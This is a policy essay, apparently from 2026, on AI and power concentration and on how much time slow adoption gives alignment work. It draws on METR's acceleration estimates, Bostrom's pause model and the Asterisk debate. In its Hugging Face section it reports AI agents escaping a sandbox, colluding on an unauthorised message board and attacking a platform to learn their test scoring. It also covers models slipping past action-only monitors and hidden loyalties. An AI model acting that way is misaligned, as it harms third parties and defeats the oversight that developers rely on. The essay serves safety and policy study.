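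Accounts of the AI's role differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier, a note that others missed, and military systems that didn't share information.

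*Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, found that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, although many early reports had blamed one. Criticism has since shifted to Maven and the outdated data.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because an old record listed it as a military site, and a person could have approved the recommendation for the same reason. In that case, AI would not have caused the original error, but it may have left people less time to notice it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that reviewers had very little time to check each target. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The unpublished investigation might help settle this.

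Minab is better evidence of weakening human control than of concentrated power. An elected government was using Maven in a foreign war, and the school strike looks like a mistake with structural causes. The war also shows the limits of fast targeting. By July the American commander had reportedly told the White House that his target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. This is some evidence against the view that superior AI would give its owner quick control of a country.

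### Concentrated power in both orders

Power could become concentrated in either order. Tools like Maven can strengthen governments and companies before general agents exist, which is why people commonly associate this risk mainly with the transformation-first order. But if general agents come first, they would make several of the routes to power easier, because a few people would control them at first, outsiders would have had little time to adapt, and courts and legislatures would still be working much as they do today.

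In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect governments and most industries to have adopted little AI in the 2027 case, so it resembles the scenario in which general AI comes before economic transformation. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 case and 7% in the 2045 case. But both think extreme concentration of power is about as likely in the 2045 case as in the 2027 case, because they expect China to have more influence by 2045. They think it is less likely in the 2035 case.

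These are rough guesses about dates, not about which development comes first. They still count against treating concentrated power as a problem in only one of the two scenarios. The order matters more for where to put safeguards. If general agents come first, a few AI companies and security agencies may make the important decisions, perhaps within months. If economic transformation comes first, those decisions will be spread across tax law, policing, procurement and employment, and there may be years to influence them.

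### AI for the people who check on governments

Barak notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and may be unable to check a government that uses AI to act faster. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI models. An AI monitor can read every document an agency produces, so officials can't hide wrongdoing in the volume of paperwork. Its operators can also erase its memory after an inspection, so they might safely show it more classified material than they would a human inspector.

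But oversight bodies need information as well as the ability to analyse it. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target. More than eight months later, they still had no published findings. The Pentagon may not have the relevant records for some strikes. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in specific airstrikes. A law requiring such records and giving legislators access to them would probably help more than a better model.

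Wider access also creates security risks. A parliamentary committee with a powerful model and secret files is an attractive target for spies, and a criminal could steal a newspaper's account and misuse its model. A funder could start with tasks that need neither secrets nor the most dangerous capabilities, such as helping an audit office trace public contracts. The office should use a different developer's model from the agency it audits, because models from the same developer could share a weakness or a hidden loyalty.

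### Refusals and hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as a loyal soldier might refuse. Barak thinks relying on a model's character to prevent concentration of power is "doomed to fail". A model on a classified network can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not realise that its task is part of a power grab. He also doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak secrets.

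His point about context is strong when each step looks routine, such as listing people who owe tax, but weaker for an order to arrest the members of a parliament. An AI system could refuse such an order without leaking anything, and this would restore some of the protection that human soldiers now provide. But it might also refuse a lawful order in an emergency, so the rules for refusing would have to be narrow and public.

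Refusals don't protect against somebody who has secretly trained the system to make an exception for them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for hidden loyalties. Besides testing the finished model, auditors would probably need to see the training data and a record of who changed what, since a system that hides its loyalty is likely to behave well in tests. A developer could check its auditors by planting a harmless loyalty in a copy of the model and seeing whether they find it.

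Auditing models would take developers' time and expose trade secrets, and every auditor given access to a model could steal it. An audit that finds no problems could also give false confidence. Even so, a record of who changed what is fairly easy to keep, and it would force anyone plotting to tamper with a model to involve or deceive more people.

### Rules for armies and governments

Contracts already set some limits on government use of AI, but these limits are fragile. CSIS describes a dispute in 2026 in which the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court.

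Someone who worries about coups could sympathise with either side. An unelected company should not decide how a democracy defends itself. But "any lawful use" may allow a great deal because surveillance law, as Barak points out, doesn't anticipate AI that can identify people from anonymous data. Legislation would be a better place for these limits than a contract, though it would take longer and a government can ignore or repeal it.

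After the dispute, a senior Pentagon official said the military would never again depend on a single company's model. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying from several developers, because a hidden loyalty in one company's models would then affect only part of the army. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to drop a company that objects to its actions. Buying from several protects the public mainly if the same legal limits apply to all of them.

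Rules could also set a minimum time for human review. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. That is far fewer than the 2,000 people of the Iraq war, so an army could staff it. But the army would lose some speed, and a rival might not follow the same rule. Extra time would not have helped at Minab if the reviewers had only the old record. American commanders have since tightened their targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That seems sensible if people also check the results. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

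### Keeping citizens' bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They admit that these measures are probably stopgaps. Each means giving up some of the benefits of AI, so firms have a reason to evade it, and more so as AI improves. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might keep its democracy but lose influence to the others.

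The way governments share AI profits may matter as much as the amount. A monthly payment that a minister can cancel gives the minister power over everyone who lives on it. If citizens instead owned shares in AI companies outright, they would have income that depended less on the government, and perhaps votes at shareholder meetings. A government could still seize the shares, and buying them would be expensive once AI companies dominated the economy.

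Measuring AI's influence is much cheaper, and private funders could pay for much of it now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's role in drafting laws and running security services. These statistics could alert voters to their loss of influence while governments still need their taxes and work, but would not restore that influence.

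## How much time slow diffusion gives for alignment

Slow adoption does little to delay misuse or the concentration of power, but it might do more to delay harm from misaligned AI. The common view is that if general agents come first, researchers will have years to make them safe while hospitals, courts and factories decide how to use them.

### The case for extra time

An agent that nobody relies on can do only limited harm. Suppose a developer releases a general agent that secretly pursues a goal they didn't intend. If banks and ministries take decades to adopt it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it will be used in its first years for tasks like checking expense claims and drafting letters. Users will still know how to do this work themselves, so they can switch the agent off without losing much.

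Slow diffusion gives early adopters time to find faults in AI agents before most firms rely on them. If an agent at a small insurance firm approves fake claims to meet a target, the firm loses some money, its competitors hear about it, and the developer has to fix the problem to keep its customers. The same fault would cost far more if agents already ran the whole insurance industry.

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022), the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that what people should work on now depends on how quickly AI advances. If AI goes very quickly from minor importance to superhuman ability, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, and the people who already worry about it have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies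 work on them for commercial reasons. People who care about catastrophic risk should then look for the parts of the problem that companies will neglect.

However, in Shlegeris's slow takeoff, AI is already a big deal before general agents exist, which is closer to transformation-first than to general-agent-first. This fits awkwardly with the idea that agents are safe because hardly anyone uses them, since faults that hardly anyone encounters won't attract much effort to fix them. The argument works best with moderate adoption, where enough people use agents to reveal their faults but few essential services depend on them. Late 2026 looks a bit like this, with about a quarter of American businesses using AI.

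### Bostrom's short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, and asks how long the patient should wait for a safer operation. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying of diseases that a well-aligned system might cure.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if the launch succeeds. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

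*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone if the launch happens now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these waits:

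| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work goes quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if the work barely reduces the risk, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

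Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Before a general agent exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can probe it, restrict it and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

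Bostrom's advice considers only people alive today, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer wait to avoid extinction. He also warns that pauses can backfire. An early pause may look pointless and discredit later ones, and a national pause may push the work into the military or to less careful countries. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to slow down while it is ahead, because that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is currently a few months ahead at most.

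Slow diffusion resembles a pause that nobody has to negotiate, except that the developer can still put the system to use. In the pause Bostrom describes, researchers spend the time studying the system under restrictions.

### Agents inside the developer

AI developers can use a new agent on the day it finishes training, because they don't need to persuade a customer and their staff already know how to use such systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each human working day. By contrast, American businesses took eleven months to increase their use of AI by seven percentage points.

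An agent inside a developer may also do unusually dangerous work, such as writing training code that can affect every later model. Boaz Barak counts AI research among the most sensitive uses of AI, and adds on Windows on Theory that closed environments allow more silent failures than products that millions of people use. Internal use therefore weakens both halves of the case for extra time, because the agents can do more harm and fewer people will notice when something goes wrong.

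The time available for alignment ends when agents become dangerous inside the developer, if that happens before wide adoption:

time available = the smaller of *A* and *D*/*s*.

*A* is the number of months until wide adoption. *D* is the number of months it would take, at the old pace of research, to get from today's internal agents to ones that can do serious harm or build stronger successors. *s* is how many times faster research now runs.

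Suppose adoption takes five years and internal agents are two years of ordinary progress away from being dangerous. If research runs twice as fast, that progress takes one year. Alignment researchers then have one year instead of five, and slower adoption would not give them more time.

A faster pace is less worrying if alignment research speeds up too. If alignment research also runs twice as fast, researchers still do 24 months of work in those 12 months. The table covers two less favorable cases, in which alignment research gets none or half of the speed-up.

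| Speed of AI research | Months available | Months' worth of alignment work, no speed-up | Months' worth of alignment work, half the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1.4 times | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Twice | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Three times | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The 24 months is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. The speed of research is easier to estimate.

### How fast AI research is going

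The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious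 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, even though METR itself is quite unsure.

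Planners also can't easily tell from released products whether AI progress is accelerating, and if they wait for those products to show it, they will react late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

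Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that models improve both because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the required speed-up in labour at very roughly ten times.

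Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelve times. This is weak evidence, since people are not very good at judging how long their work would have taken without help. But if Cotra is even half right, human labour is becoming a small part of the research, and each better model could speed up work on the next.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. A doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though such a shortage could still appear later.

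Before the assessment, the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps had agreed in Asterisk that automating part of AI research would leave something else as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up but not dramatically. Whether a doubling is dramatic is debatable, but METR looked for the bottleneck and didn't find one.

OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's data for the six months to July show that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

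In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November, however, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives to research, which is compatible with steady progress.

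Planners could reasonably use a speed of 1.4 to 2 for now, which gives 12 to 17 months in the example. DeepMind's figures are a reason to keep some plans for a slower world.

Alignment research may not get the full speed-up, because much of it depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a model is hiding something. The last column of the table therefore seems more realistic than an equal speed-up.

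### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents have already caused harm outside the company that developed them, without anyone adopting them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's investigation found that about 1,200 were communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

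This failure was far from catastrophic, and it supports part of the case for extra time because it came early, people investigated it, and the developer changed its practices. But it came from a test inside the company, so slow adoption by banks and hospitals did nothing to prevent it.

Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of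 an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The review before staff use may be the most valuable of these changes, because it comes when internal use begins. The pauses lasted less than a month in total, so they gave little extra time compared with the twelve months that doubling research speed removes in the example.

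Restricting one model can also just move the research to another. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI found that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week in the training work it analysed, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. This is still an improvement if those other models are weaker and safer. But anyone designing a pause should decide how to use the freed computing power, and alignment research is an obvious candidate.

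OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Even a company willing to pause alone has reason to want such rules, since a lead of a few months doesn't allow a very long pause.

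### Would dangerous misalignment give warning?

Barak thinks we should be able to see a catastrophe of this kind coming. He describes the misalignment of current models as *bounded*. A model may cheat at a task, follow only the letter of its instructions, or pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks rules any sensible user would want it to keep. But it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. He doesn't attribute this to a lack of ability, since one OpenAI model needed 125 pages to summarise its reasoning about a mathematical problem and so could clearly carry out a long plan.

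If misalignment is bounded, developers can have one model do the work and another check it for bad behaviour. The two models have no reason to collude, because they have different tasks and no shared secret goal. Developers can catch more failures by adding monitors or using stronger ones. Barak accepts that more capable models may start to scheme, so he wants developers to monitor models throughout training and notice scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it.

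The break-in mostly fits Barak's description. The agents seem to have cared about their test scores, which are at least related to the task. They did cooperate without permission, but they were working on the same test, while his argument is about an agent and a monitor with different jobs. The break-in does show that a bounded aim can still lead to harm well beyond the task.

In Barak's account of AI research, misalignment could also cause trouble without scheming. If each generation of models helps to train the next, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, because staying level would be a remarkable coincidence. If it grew by 10% with each generation, it would be about 2.6 times as bad after ten generations, whereas if it shrank by 10% each time, about a third would remain. Faster research fits more generations into a year, which leaves people less time to notice whether misalignment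 is growing or shrinking. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, mainly through investment and careful work.

Early warning is also useful only if people can see it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. For example, an agent may write that it plans to change a test so that its code passes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that monitoring this reasoning is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the Institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

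The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would try to escape unprompted. But it is a reason not to wait for warning signs, because a model that started scheming in 2027 might leave fewer traces than one that started in 2025. The Institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Barak may well be right about today's models, but his argument is a better reason to spend money on monitoring now than to relax.

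### What to do with the first year

Safety work should start with the developers' own systems, because that is where time is likely to run out. An agent that runs experiments doesn't need write access to the software that monitors it, and an agent that helps train a successor shouldn't be the only one checking the result. The two camps writing in Asterisk agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies. Developers can take these precautions without solving alignment.

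Research on monitoring is nearly as urgent, because models' reasoning may not stay readable. While models still write down most of their plans, researchers can run two monitors on the same work, one that reads the reasoning and one that sees only the actions, then measure what the second one misses and work on closing that gap. This experiment will be much less informative once the reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing.

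Private funders can pay for outside assessments, though they can't reorganise a developer's computers. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. At that rate, assessing five developers four times a year would take about eleven people. Finding them may be easier than getting access. Companies can refuse access, though governments could require it.

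Assessments also have to be quick. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That was nearly four months later, almost a third of the year in the example. Assessors could send the company and a regulator a short private warning within days and deliver the full report later.

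Alignment researchers should probably keep the work that needs judgement, such as choosing problems and designing tests, and hand over more of the work that a computer can check. Developers could reserve computing power for safety work in the first weeks after each new model finishes training, when Bostrom expects the fastest progress. Theoretical projects that need five years are still worth some money, because DeepMind's steady progress may prove the better guide. But these projects shouldn't delay work that could be useful within twelve months.

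## Sorting measures by whether they help in both orders

A measure that reduces one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting access to powerful models can concentrate power. Someone who doesn't know whether economic transformation or general AI will come first can still act, as long as they can tell which measures help in both orders and which help in only one.

### A sorting procedure

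A planner can ask what a proposed measure would do if economic transformation came first, and what it would do if general agents came first. If the measure would cause real harm in either case, and not just waste money, the planner should also ask how quickly and completely people could undo it.

Suppose a state government is thinking of hiring ten engineers who understand the most capable AI models. If economic transformation comes first, they can check the AI services that hospitals and the tax office buy. If general agents come first, they can read developers' reports on agents that nobody outside the companies has used. The state should hire them now, because they can help in either order, neither job does any harm, and it can find them other work if it turns out not to need them.

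If a measure helps in one order and does nothing in the other, how much effort it deserves depends on how likely the order in which it helps is. A measure that helps in one order but does harm in the other may still be worth trying on a small scale or with an expiry date, provided people can undo it. If they can't, it is usually better to wait for stronger evidence about which will come first.

Repealing a rule doesn't always undo its effects. If a government lifts a ban on releasing model weights, developers can publish them the next day. But if it allows release and later bans it, everyone who downloaded the weights still has them. Restrictions are therefore easier to reverse in principle than permissions, although the companies and agencies that benefit from a restriction will lobby to keep it.

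A rough calculation shows when this difference should decide the matter. Count the benefit of having a model openly available for a year as 1. Let *q* be the chance that a year of testing would reveal a serious danger, and *H* the harm that the danger would cause if the weights were already public. Holding the weights back for a year is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > 1.

The harm has to be more than 20 times the year's benefit if *q* is 5%, and more than 100 times if *q* is 1%. But if another developer will release an equally dangerous model in three months, holding back only delays the harm, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders accomplish in that time.

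In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar test, which favours policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong. They reject the more usual method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, because estimates of catastrophic AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that compromise will work. For example, a licence that binds American companies but not foreign developers of open-weight models could concentrate power at home without containing the risk.

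Sorting doesn't initially require probabilities, since hiring the engineers makes sense on almost any estimate of which change comes first. But it doesn't show which of two good measures to fund when there is money for only one.

### Resilience in four groups

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm. They think precaution doesn't work well because AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use a system. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works better, but it is often unclear what caused the harm.

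Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience policies into four groups, and call three of them "no regret" because they should help whatever happens with AI. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds the ability to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules, and technical expertise in government. The third provides more direct defences, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.

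The remaining measures promote competition between AI developers, and even between regulators, and make AI widely available, partly through open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue the measures cautiously and prepare to change course.

Their distinction doesn't quite match the two orders, because general agents could arrive first and then spread slowly, in which case much of the normal-technology view would still hold. Wide availability is most dangerous if general agents come first and then improve very quickly, as on Forethought's silent path.

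"No regret" is also slightly too strong for the other groups. An AI security agent needs wide access to a hospital's network to protect it. If general agents come first and turn out to be misaligned, thousands of hospitals may already have given them that access. Helping defenders adopt AI is still a good policy, but hospitals should limit what the agents can change without approval.

Some people who take general AI seriously also want resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about a race in which each country believes that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, borrowing from the strategies that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

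### What the two camps agree on

If people who expect very different futures support the same policy, that is a good sign that it is robust. In their November 2025 statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor supported more alignment research and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors evaluate models during training and at the end of it. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

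Two points on the list are more surprising. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who fear a rapid takeover by AI, agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

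The two camps shared a forecast about AI and scientific discovery that did badly, but that doesn't count for much against the policies they share. Each camp could support a policy for its own reasons, so most of the policies don't depend on that forecast.

But the two sides disagree about how far safety can rely on defences other than alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps, but that other controls can also help manage the effects of using AI systems. The *AI 2027* forecasters accept this for weaker systems. For AI that matches top humans at nearly everything, they consider alignment extremely important, because they expect the other controls to fail as systems become superhuman. The AI Futures Project had already disputed the claim that control without alignment is enough.

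The July break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. That supports the *AI 2027* forecasters, since a flaw in the software can defeat a barrier built from it. But Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so a defence further downstream did work, though late. For now, both sides can support stronger barriers and better detection, but they would probably disagree about whether the next million dollars should go to more of these measures or to alignment.

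### Control or distribution

On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak describes many of the remaining conflicts as choices between *control* and *distribution*. Control means restricting advanced models, or information about AI research, to governments and trusted organisations. Distribution means giving many people access and making governments and AI companies reveal how they use AI. He thinks neither extreme would end well, and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

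Nonproliferation, which limits the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, is the clearest example of control. Governments can pursue it through export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing models, and bans on open-weight release. It is most appealing if general agents come first, because a government can watch all the organisations that have such agents when there are only a handful.

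Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the rules would have to become more and more intrusive. It also creates single points of failure. If most products run on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their own researchers can study them closely enough for some kinds of safety work.

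These objections are strong if society needs nonproliferation to last for decades. They are weaker if general agents come first and alignment researchers mainly need another year, since even imperfect nonproliferation might last that long. The single point of failure is a problem in either order.

Open release has roughly the opposite effects. It lets small companies compete and outsiders study the models, and it makes it harder for one government or firm to monopolise AI. However, nobody can monitor or switch off a misaligned agent running on thousands of private computers.

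Barak is particularly worried about sudden restrictions after a scare. In one of his scenarios, many voters already blame AI for lost jobs when terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public. AI companies still use them for research, security agencies use them too, and China starts its own secret programme. Each country fears what the other has, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The restriction confines new models to company research and security agencies, where Barak thinks AI use is riskiest, and leaves fewer outsiders able to notice a failure.

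Barak would rather keep releasing models widely and monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, but is much less likely to if the questions could expose the whole operation. To protect privacy, he suggests that only AI monitors with strict rules about what they may report should see users' data. Barak works at OpenAI, which sells this kind of access, so he isn't a neutral judge. Monitoring also doesn't address the use of open-weight models.

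A pause in AI development is harder to place between control and distribution. Barak finds a pause most convincing as a way to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. Stopping only the training of new models could intensify the race to sell existing ones. Verifying a pause might also require intrusive inspections that concentrate power. However, Barak notes that a recent plan from the AI Futures Project combines a pause with complete research transparency and broad diffusion.

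### When a restriction is extraordinary

Thompson's argument that AI may justify keeping some products off the market led Kapoor and Narayanan to define what makes a government intervention extraordinary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list three features. The intervention responds to harm that people expect but haven't yet seen. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customers might misuse its product. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention needs a better justification the more of these features it has and the more strongly it has them.

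They don't treat every restriction as extreme. Voluntary testing before release is low on their scale, and could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They also consider export controls on chips modest, but not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples support more than one conclusion. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This shows that a government can restrict a useful technology for poor reasons and that a democracy can undo the mistake. But terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of federal surveillance.

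The case for restriction is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can prepare for it in detail, as with the unexpected abilities that worry Thompson. According to the summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that superintelligence could upset the military balance, help terrorists or escape human control. If any of these could happen within months of a general agent appearing, it would be unwise to wait for the first disaster as evidence that restrictions are needed.

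Resilience also depends on governments doing many ordinary things well, such as passing budgets, coordinating agencies and helping thousands of schools and hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government isn't known for this, and that restricting a few companies is easier. They reply that when a restriction fails, the damage is greater if there is no other defense, and that a restriction could fail if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models. This is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but a weaker objection to a short restriction that gives hospitals time to install a fix.

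### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that enact several of the proposals the two camps share. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

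| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |

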